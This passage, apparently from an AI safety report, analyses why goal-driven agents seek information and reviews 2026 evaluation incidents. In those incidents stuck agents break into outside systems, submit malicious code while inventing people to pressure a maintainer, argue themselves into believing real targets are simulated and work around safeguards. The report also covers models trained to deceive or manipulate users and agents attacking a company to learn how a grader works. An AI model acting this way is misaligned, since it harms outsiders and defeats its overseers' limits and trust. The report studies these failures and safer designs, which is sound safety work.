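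This works only if the bystanders can trace the harm. If they trace it half the time, the expected bill is 7.5 and the agent still expects to gain 0.5 from the experiment. They would need to trace it more than 53% of the time to deter this agent. In the price-monitoring example, the owner of the overloaded service can see the traffic but can't identify the account behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that an agent's harmful order may have several joint causes, such as a misleading web page, the model that relied on it and the person who gave the agent authority to buy. An agent may also repeat an error many times before anyone notices.

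Another remedy is to decide in advance what losses to accept. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) contrasts open-ended exploration with declared experiments. An agent that explores may try an unusual action on any machine or customer at any time, with no limit on its losses. A declared experiment specifies beforehand who or what will take part, for how long and with which actions, so the operator knows where losses will occur. It also caps the loss that a simulator predicts.

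Parikh and colleagues prove that the actual loss can exceed the cap by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors. If nobody has tried an action, the simulator's prediction of the result may rest only on its initial assumptions. The cap is therefore least reliable for trials like the one at 190 degrees, which a stuck agent often has the most reason to run.

### Steering the answer

Suppose the operators rate the reactor agent's work every week, and the agent's goal is a high rating. The agent would benefit from learning what the operators think, and it might also benefit from changing what they think. Everitt and colleagues use the term "instrumental control incentive" for a reason to influence something in order to achieve a goal.

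To test for one, imagine that the agent could choose how its decision affects a single variable X while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If that choice would make a difference to its expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In an influence diagram, this is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility:

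decision → X → utility

The moisture of the raw material has value of information, but the agent has no control incentive on it because its choice of temperature can't change the moisture. The agent does have a control incentive on the operators' opinion, because its weekly report can change that opinion and the opinion affects the rating. The agent has no such incentive on variables that it can influence but that don't affect its goal. For example, if running the reactor hotter also warms the control room, the agent has no incentive to warm the room unless the room's temperature affects the rating.

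An agent with a factual question usually has no reason to bias the answer. If it asks an engineer for the yield at 190 degrees, an overly optimistic answer will lead it to a worse choice. But if the answer determines the agent's goal, the agent may do better by getting an answer that makes the goal easy to achieve.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because succeeding as a doctor is harder. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so a child who maximises reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and in effect chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask.

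Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her to get the easier goal, because 9 is more than 1. The child accepts a certain loss by doing so, since asking the father would have been better by either standard, giving 10 instead of 9 as a banker or 1 instead of 0 as a doctor.

An agent can also influence its goal by not asking about it. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple simulated agent in a version of the task where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. As long as it asked neither, the agent gave each career equal weight. It learned to go straight for the banker's money, which scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. Similarly, a reactor agent that expects the operators to rule out its plan may do better by its own measure if it never asks them.

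To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues propose that a learning process should be "unriggable", meaning that no policy can change the conclusion the agent should expect to reach. With two possible answers, the condition is:

P("banker" if the child asks the mother) = P("banker" if the child asks the father)

More generally, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with must be the same for every policy, from every point in the agent's history. A rational agent's beliefs about a fixed fact already work this way. The probability it assigns now equals the average of the probabilities it might assign after looking, so it can't expect to push its belief in a chosen direction. If the child thinks that the parents always agree and that both answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives a 50% chance of "banker", and the condition holds.

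An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it scores by losing. The process is unriggable because, either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win. But the agent will reverse the reward, because it is easier to lose on purpose than to win. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect.

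Both conditions are hard to meet. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while the agent is running, but designers usually want that ability so they can correct mistakes. They could avoid this conflict by giving the agent the goal that people would have written down if nobody had switched it on. The agent can't change that goal by influencing what people write now. However, it has to estimate something that never happened, and its designers may have to define exactly what counts as asking a person.

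A person may not even have a fixed goal for the agent to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them after seeing enough. Showing the user these theories gives the system a reward of −100 at first and then +100 at each step, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will show them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either rewarded undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

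Training can produce this kind of steering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get approval from users played by other language models. It learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use when a user would approve. When only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations were open to such manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the others. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit the source of its feedback, even if it behaved well beforehand. It doesn't show how often an agent would steer people while gathering information, because the model was trained to win approval and the users were simulated.

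Designers could try to limit steering by making agents short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its current action has no incentive to control what happens later. It wouldn't spend this week winning over its operators to improve next week's rating. But it could still gain by influencing the approval it gets now. Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy-style conversations in which it gave only one reply, and it still learned to manipulate people.

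### Four questions before looking

These risks suggest four questions to ask about any act of information-seeking: whether it is reversible, who bears the burden, who permitted it, and whether it changes what it measures. The table applies these questions to six things the reactor agent might do.

| Action | Reversible? | Who pays? | Who permitted it? | Changes what it measures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
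| Read the moisture sensor | Yes | Almost nobody | The operators | No |
| Run at 175 degrees for a day | Yes, apart from any lost yield | The plant | The operators | Probably not |
| Run at 190 degrees for a day | Unknown | The plant, and its neighbours if the reactor fails | Nobody | Yes, if the heat damages the catalyst |
| Read the engineer's private email | No, the engineer's privacy is gone | The engineer and their correspondents | Nobody | Perhaps, if the engineer finds out |
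| Query a supplier's prices thousands of times an hour | Mostly | The supplier and its other customers | Perhaps only the plant's owner | Perhaps, if the supplier reacts |
| Ask the operators a leading question | Not always | The operators, in time and perhaps in a bad decision | The operators | Yes |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Reading the email wouldn't harm the reactor, but it would still be a serious intrusion. The agent should also treat an answer of "unknown" as a warning. If it has no data on yields at 190 degrees, it probably has none on whether damage at that temperature would be permanent.

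Permission must come from someone entitled to give it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that the person who authorises an agent's action is often not the person who needs a remedy afterwards. The plant's owner can't consent on behalf of the supplier's other customers. Medical researchers have had frameworks for experiments on people since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, but *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without comparable safeguards. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, consider these questions urgent for systems that run experiments autonomously in areas like transport.

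Designers can test whether a question steers the answer by checking whether the agent would ask the same person in the same words if it expected the opposite reply. "Shall I raise the yield by running the plant harder?" would probably fail this test, because it leaves out the extra wear on the pump. The agent could instead give the operators its estimates of the yield and the wear, and ask which setting they prefer.

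## What have AI agents done when a task had them stuck?

Several times in 2026, agents that could not finish a task turned to computers and people unrelated to it. The most detailed accounts come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most cases occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Because the agent's assigned goal in these exercises is to find information, the cases are ambiguous evidence of any wider tendency to seek it.

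### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an evaluation that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people or organisations. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its own model, Claude Mythos 5.

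| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

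AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks lead models to more creative and more transgressive solutions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs the agent went beyond the scope even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution, so being stuck can't be the whole cause. It might still make such behaviour more likely, but ten runs, nine of them from one model, are too few to show by how much.

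### Four dead ends

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four other incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions didn't specify which systems the agents could touch. They ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

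| Model | How it got stuck | What it did next | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Tried to stop, couldn't, and broke into an outsider's machine | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked the permitted target about 1,800 times without finding the flag | Copied and altered the user records of a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
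| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Tested whether its network was real, decided it was a replica, and broke into an outsider's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It couldn't open the accounts its plan required | Kept trying for over 1,000 actions, then published malicious software and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

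Opus 4.7 comes closest to the reactor agent, because it kept working as before, made no progress, and then searched more widely. Mythos 5 fits this pattern badly, because it committed to its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, so a long plateau can't have driven it to look outside. It plateaued later, while carrying out the plan.

The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but Anthropic's software ignored the command because of a fault. The model tried seven more times. An agent with a strong drive to explore would hardly have kept trying to end the task.

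Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That count is weak evidence of how often stuck agents leave their test environments, because the search didn't establish how many of the agents were stuck or had a way out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, reports that models used various configuration errors in their test environments but didn't compromise any system outside them.

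### A test with a biased reader

When the internal research model lost its target, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the network it could reach was the real internet. The theory of information would support this choice. The results were mixed. For example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast.

Anthropic checked how well the model had read these results by showing them one at a time to a fresh copy of the same model.

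| How the result was read | During the run | By a fresh copy |
|---|---|---|
| As a sign of the real internet | 31% | 66% |
| As a sign of a simulation | 38% | – |
| As ambiguous | 24% | – |
| No view stated | 7% | – |

When Anthropic reran this part of the transcript, the model concluded in 75% of reruns that its surroundings were simulated. The gap was wider for Mythos 5, whose reasoning clearly treated about 1% of the results in its run as signs of the real internet, while fresh copies judged 79% of them that way. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet.

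Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context. That context included a false statement that the model had no internet access, which should make a replica seem somewhat more likely. Other results are harder to excuse. In reruns where the research model saw only unambiguous signs of a real network, it left the real targets alone but always looked for a simulated one instead of giving up. When Anthropic asked the model whether its reasoning had been biased, it agreed at least partly every time.

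Good's theorem assumes that an agent uses its evidence properly, and these two models failed in different ways. When signs of a real system were added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. Knowing whether the target was real therefore had no value to Mythos 5, which would explain why it never checked. An agent that valued only the flag and gave no weight to outsiders' losses would behave this way.

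The research model's conclusion about whether its target was real affected its actions. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the target was real, the model backed off in every rerun. It could continue the task only if it concluded that the target was simulated. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example similarly gets a convenient answer by asking whichever parent will name the easier career, but the model got its answer by interpreting its own tests.

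### Failure as evidence of permission

AISI found the same one-sidedness in models' reasoning about its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the maintainer involved was a real person. They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task.

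Two of the model's arguments came directly from being stuck. In 26% of answers, it said that other ways in looked blocked, and in 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable. From this it inferred that the designers must have put the maintainer there as the way in. Järviniemi and colleagues reject both arguments as circular, because both depend on the assumption that the attack was part of the exercise.

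A failed search still provides some information. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that an exercise has a solution inside the practice network. It sees a 5% chance that the designers meant it to go outside and a 5% chance that the exercise is broken. It then searches the network thoroughly enough to find an inside solution 95% of the time if there is one, and finds nothing. The chance that it was meant to go outside and the chance that the exercise is broken each rise to 34%. If the agent assumes from the start that every exercise works, the chance that it was meant to go outside rises to 53%.

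The early Opus 4.6 and the research model were both working on exercises that had in fact broken. An agent can't confirm that an exercise is broken by searching harder. Whoever set the exercise could have quickly confirmed it, but the agents couldn't ask because no person took part in these runs after they started.

### Offering a way out

Anthropic tested what the research model would do if it could end the task. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could stop without penalty, using a command and giving a valid reason, if it believed a fault had made the task impossible. They then reran the transcript from two points.

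In reruns starting after the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. In reruns starting later, when it was questioning whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. By then it had other theories about where the flag might be, so it may no longer have considered the task impossible.

This is good evidence that the model didn't value exploring the network for its own sake, since it gave up the chance as soon as it could. It is weaker evidence that having no way to stop caused the incident, because the new instructions both provided a way to stop and told the model that the environment might be faulty. In the calculation above, the warning about the environment would be enough to make going outside look less justified.

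The original run also ended better than most of its reruns. The model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, and in none when the real name was replaced with a fictitious one.

### Facts and prohibitions

Opus 4.7 knew that it had found a real company. When researchers interrupted it to ask, it said so in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also said it was authorised to be there. They then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. It could have worked this out without new data, but it considered ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

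The researchers next edited what Opus 4.7 saw before it approached the company's site. The table shows the share of reruns in which it then acted against the site. An action counts as "looking only" if the model only read pages or user data, and as "going further" if it changed something, scanned the system or tried to get past a login.

| Added to the transcript | Looking only | Going further | Total |
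|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record made little difference, unsurprisingly, since the model already treated the company as real. The notice stopped nearly all the more aggressive actions but less than 60% of the looking. Some of the remaining looking was harmless, such as browsing public pages. Still, the model apparently applied a ban on access less strictly to reading than to changing things, which matters if the main danger from a stuck agent is what it reads.

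Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mythos 5, starting just before it submitted its malicious code. To the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, they added up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these details, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm somebody and was out of scope. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. That drop is the larger effect, though the researchers stress how worrying the remaining three attacks are.

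Mythos 5 did sometimes stop when told the facts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica ended its attempts to publish the software by the original route. In 22% of reruns, though, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. That line appeared in the output immediately before the model's next step, while AISI's 16 details were spread through a long summary. Another experiment showed that the position of such information matters a great deal. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the decision.

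| Turns since the reminder | Stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The reminder was still true after three turns, and the model hadn't learned anything that made outside systems more useful, so a change in the value of information can't explain the decline.

### Outside hacking exercises

An agent in a hacking exercise is told to break into something, so its behaviour there may not carry over to other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, and got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required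 an access token or a fee.

That last group most resembles the case of the reactor agent reading the engineer's email. The agent was seeking data, someone had blocked the permitted way to get it, and the agent found another. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it couldn't finish the task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the cases, but notes that people give agents vague tasks every day.

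An agent can also learn a good deal without breaking into anything. In April 2026 AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The test shows that an agent can work out this kind of information, but not whether a plateau would prompt it to try.

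Simulations give better estimates of how common such behaviour is. Anthropic tested agents on software engineering, data and machine-learning tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

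Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking scenarios, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. All eight models they tested frequently investigated an outside target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%.

The low rates for newer Claude models may not reflect better behaviour in real use, because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

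### Why did they do it?

Persistence explains much of this behavior. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model was pursuing anything except its assigned task, and AISI reached a similar view of its own case. Persistence is compatible with an instrumental incentive to seek information. An agent that won't give up on finding a flag will look for whatever might lead to it, because the flag is its goal. But the incidents give little support to the idea that these models had a drive to seek information.

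Habits from training probably explain why some models persisted so much more than others. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on a few tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and only accepting failure earned a reward. The other version's training left out those tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released this second version, partly because employees found it more usable, but now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

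A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A copy of the model from midway through training averaged about 5.2. The released Mythos 5, which continued from that copy, averaged 4.1, and a version that continued with more training on respecting limits averaged 2.8. Nobody has separately tested the penalty for asking questions. In theory, the penalty should make a stuck agent rely more on probing, since it makes asking less attractive without changing the value of an experiment.

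Training that rewards cheating appears to make stuck agents more likely to take harmful actions. Anthropic gave models a simulated exercise in which they could get the flag only by attacking an outside company. Eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs. Still, Anthropic found no single cause of the bias in Mythos 5, and milder forms of it became less common as that model's training went on.

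Unclear instructions also contributed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the false statement about internet access, not "a model deciding to break out". The configuration error did matter, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 dismissed so much evidence that the statement was wrong. And in AISI's incident, the evaluators had granted internet access on purpose. But AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the experiments with prohibitions suggest that telling them would have helped.

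The disabled safeguards explain why the actions got through, but not why the models attempted them. Anthropic estimates that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also tested a different safeguard, which checks each proposed action and lets the agent continue after a refusal. When refused, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company and went back to gathering information. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests.

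### How to tell information-seeking apart

Experiments could distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has reported any. The simplest would be to rerun AISI's 100 scenarios without the failed attempts. If agents that had only started the task investigated outside targets just as often, being stuck would not be the reason they do so.

Another experiment would vary whether the agent lacks computation or information. In one version, the agent could work out the answer from the records it already holds, but only with a lot of computation. In the other, the records would not contain enough information to work out the answer. An agent that looks beyond its records because it needs information should do so mainly in the second version, provided it can tell the two apart, whereas an agent that simply keeps trying things would do so in both.

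To tell a drive from an incentive, researchers could adapt the example of the gauge on the disused tank by letting a stuck agent open a system that is clearly irrelevant to its task. They could also give the agent the flag partway through, leave the network open, and see whether it keeps looking.

The incidents also don't show what a stuck agent does when it can ask somebody. To test this, researchers could add an operator who knows whether the exercise is broken and answers within a few turns. An agent that lacked information should ask the operator before it tries an outside system, because it would learn from the answer whether to continue. If it used an outside system without asking, or ignored the answer, a lack of information would be a poor explanation for its behavior.

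## Can an agent gather information without the dangerous incentives?

Designers can make information-seeking safer, but no known design removes the incentive from an agent that has an important goal and lacks information it needs. They can confine the agent to experiments it can show to be safe, or make it assume the worst about anything untried. They can also stop rewarding it for information it can't use. A more radical proposal is to have a system with no goal of its own suggest experiments and let people decide which to run.

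### Widening the limits step by step

The reactor agent's limit of 180 degrees rules out every trial above it, safe or not. The operators could replace the limit with a rule for extending it, such as SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe it, the agent starts with a few settings that people know to be safe and a threshold that some measured quantity f must never fall below. It also needs a bound, L, on how fast f can change between two settings x and x′ that are a distance d apart:

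|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Suppose f is the gap between the reactor's pressure and the pressure at which a relief valve opens. The gap must stay at 2 bar or more, and the engineers are sure that it changes by at most 0.5 bar per degree. After some runs at 180 degrees, the agent is confident that the gap there is at least 5 bar. Six degrees higher, the gap must still be at least:

5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2

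The agent may therefore go up to 186 degrees. If it finds a gap of at least 3.5 bar there, it can add another 3 degrees. If the gap at 189 is at least 2.6 bar, it can add 1.2 more, which brings 190 within the safe range. But if the gap at 186 is only 2.2 bar, the agent can add 0.4 degrees, and its steps will keep shrinking as the gap approaches 2 bar.

SafeOpt chooses from the safe settings that might be the best and those where a measurement might extend the safe range. It tries whichever of these has the most uncertain outcome. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves, for a later version of the algorithm, that the safe range must grow within a limited number of trials if it can grow at all. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the idea to systems that change over time, where the agent must also be able to get back from wherever it goes.

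These guarantees depend on the bound being correct. If the chemistry changes above 180 degrees and the gap shrinks by 1 bar per degree, the gap at 186 could be −1 bar, and the valve would already have opened. Records from 160 to 180 degrees can't rule out such a change.

In practice, the guarantees have usually been missing. SafeOpt's statistical estimates require a second bound, on how complicated f can be, which people can rarely work out from what they know. Fiedler and colleagues believe that every implementation before theirs used rules of thumb instead, which voids the proof. They also warn that valid bounds can be so conservative that the algorithm never explores. Their variant needs only the smoothness bound for safety, and it outperformed the leading alternative on several types of test function. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) instead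 drops the smoothness bound and relies on the statistical estimates to tune the controllers of small drones.

Safe optimisation also protects only what it measures. It would not stop the agent from reading the engineer's private email, because doing so leaves the reactor's pressure unchanged. The rule also restricts which trials the agent runs but doesn't change what it would gain from the forbidden ones, so an agent able to override the rule would still have a reason to do so.

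### Assuming the worst

An agent can be cautious about dangers that nobody has thought to measure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects possible models of its world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

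Suppose the reactor agent has three models of what would happen at 190 degrees. It assigns a 70% probability to a model in which the yield is 90%, 26% to one in which the yield is 84%, and 4% to one in which the reactor is ruined and yields nothing. In all three models, staying at 180 yields 82%. The expected yield at 190 is 84.8%, so an agent that maximised expected yield would move there.

With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent would move too. The two most probable models cover 96% of its belief, so it ignores the possibility of ruin, and its worst case is 84%. With β at 0.97, it must include the third model, its worst case falls to zero, and it stays at 180. The protection therefore depends on the designers' choice of β and on the agent giving real dangers enough probability to be counted.

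The agent can also hand control to a mentor. It does so when its own worst case is zero, or when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agents ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Like the option to quit that Anthropic gave its research model, handing over control gives a stuck agent a permitted action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its chance of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that designers can make it very unlikely that the agent will ever be the first to cause an event of a given complexity. The designers don't have to name the event, which is useful because nobody can list everything a stuck agent might try. But the guarantee no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it.

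The evidence for this design is mathematical, and the calculation may be intractable in general. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose later agent is designed to avoid a large hypothetical loss instead, also point out that the 2020 design's safety guarantee weakens as the environment gets more complex, and that there is no estimate of how soon the agent will catch up with its mentor.

The most serious objection for an agent on a plateau also applies to Ebtekar and Cohen's agent. If an agent treats 190 degrees as too risky and its mentor never tries it, the agent will stay at 82%.

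### Learning only what the decision needs

Some experiments don't help even with the agent's own goal, and designers can remove the reason to run them. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2022) studies a car that doesn't know how altruistic another driver is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the car can choose between two manoeuvres. The first is worth 5 if the other driver cooperates and −2 otherwise, and the second is worth 1 if they cooperate and 0 otherwise. The driver will cooperate with the first manoeuvre if their altruism is above 0.42, and with the second only if it is above 0.83.

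Suppose the car tries the first manoeuvre and the driver cooperates, so the car now knows how to get a payoff of 5 every time. The table shows three ways to measure what it would learn by trying the second manoeuvre. The information gain is converted to bits, and the value of information is calculated from the same payoffs.

| Measure | Before the driver cooperates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
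| Expected reward gain | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0 |

The information gain rises because the remaining possibilities are more evenly balanced, so a car rewarded for information would have more reason to run a useless test. Geary and colleagues propose a measure called expected reward gain, which falls. They say a measure has "information sufficiency" if the motivation to explore fades once further information stops being useful.

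Their measure is only a rough substitute for the value of information. It adds up how far the car's estimates would move for every manoeuvre, including any the car won't choose. The value of information is zero in both columns because the first manoeuvre is the better choice whatever the second one reveals.

This difference matters in their simulated lane merge. The car can force its way in ahead of the other driver, which earns a reward of 3 if the driver gives way and −10 if not. It can also merge behind for a guaranteed reward of 1, or nudge towards the lane to see how the driver reacts. A nudge shows whether the driver's altruism is above 0.5, but the driver will give way to a forced merge if it is above 0.28.

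When the driver's altruism was 0.2, a car rewarded for information gain nudged and then merged behind. The car rewarded for expected reward gain nudged and then tried to force its way in, because only that could show whether the driver's altruism was between 0.28 and 0.5. It gave up only when the driver did not yield. But with a very altruistic driver, only the car rewarded for expected reward gain merged ahead.

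The published payoffs help explain the risky attempt. If the car knows only that the driver's altruism is below 0.5, a forced merge has a 44% chance of success and is worth −4.2 on average. The measure adds a bonus of 6.4, bringing the total to 2.2, compared with 1 for merging behind. The bonus is so large because the outcome is so uncertain, and possible bad news adds as much to it as possible good news.

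An agent that used the true value of information wouldn't force a merge with a driver it expected to meet only once, since it would lose 5.2 on average compared with merging behind. But if it expected to meet the same driver repeatedly, it would have a 44% chance of gaining 2 at every later merge, and after six later merges the expected gains would exceed the initial loss. The value of information also grows in proportion to the stakes. If every payoff in the catalyst example were 1,000 times larger, perfect information would be worth 20,000 instead of 20.

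An agent that valued information only for the decision at hand would not study a disused tank. But it would still have an incentive to run a trial at 190 degrees, because the result would affect its decision.

Agents have already done harm to get information that seemed relevant to their task. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an incident, reported by OpenAI in July 2026, in which about 700 of its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers in a set of security exercises, but they believed that the automatic grader would reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. It checked only whether the answers were correct, so the information had no value. But the agents didn't know that, so a rule against gathering irrelevant information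 wouldn't have stopped them.

### Separating the proposal from the trial

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system that has no goal in the outside world. Their Scientist AI would generate theories to explain its data and answer questions by averaging over those theories. It could also suggest experiments for people to run.

To rate an experiment, the system picks a theory at random according to its current beliefs, then picks a result that the theory makes likely. It repeats this many times to estimate the expected information gain. A separate generator learns to suggest experiments more often when they are likely to be more informative.

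Suppose one theory predicts that the yield keeps rising above 180 degrees, and another, equally likely, predicts that it falls. If a trial at 190 would point to the right theory 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information. If a trial at 175 would do so only 55% of the time, it provides 0.007 bits. The system can calculate both figures without anyone running either trial, and its training doesn't reward it if somebody runs the better one. The reactor agent, in contrast, expects a higher yield if the trial at 190 goes ahead.

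In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal requirement for the Predictor, the part of the system that makes predictions. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and developers must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions. Developers can add later results only to the data for a new training run. The data also separate facts from claims, so "the supplier said the catalyst is safe" records what the supplier said and leaves open whether the catalyst is safe.

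They then prove a limit on the risk of producing a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the chance of a specified harm too far even with a safety filter in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The proof is simple, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either directly.

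The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor screens a chatbot's messages and would have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. But real errors can have a common cause, and a single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000.

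A system without goals can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. The 2025 proposal discusses forecasts that come true because somebody publishes them, such as a prediction that sways an election. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, the Predictor models the effects of releasing an answer, and ordinary software with explicit, audited rules makes any choice between several self-fulfilling answers.

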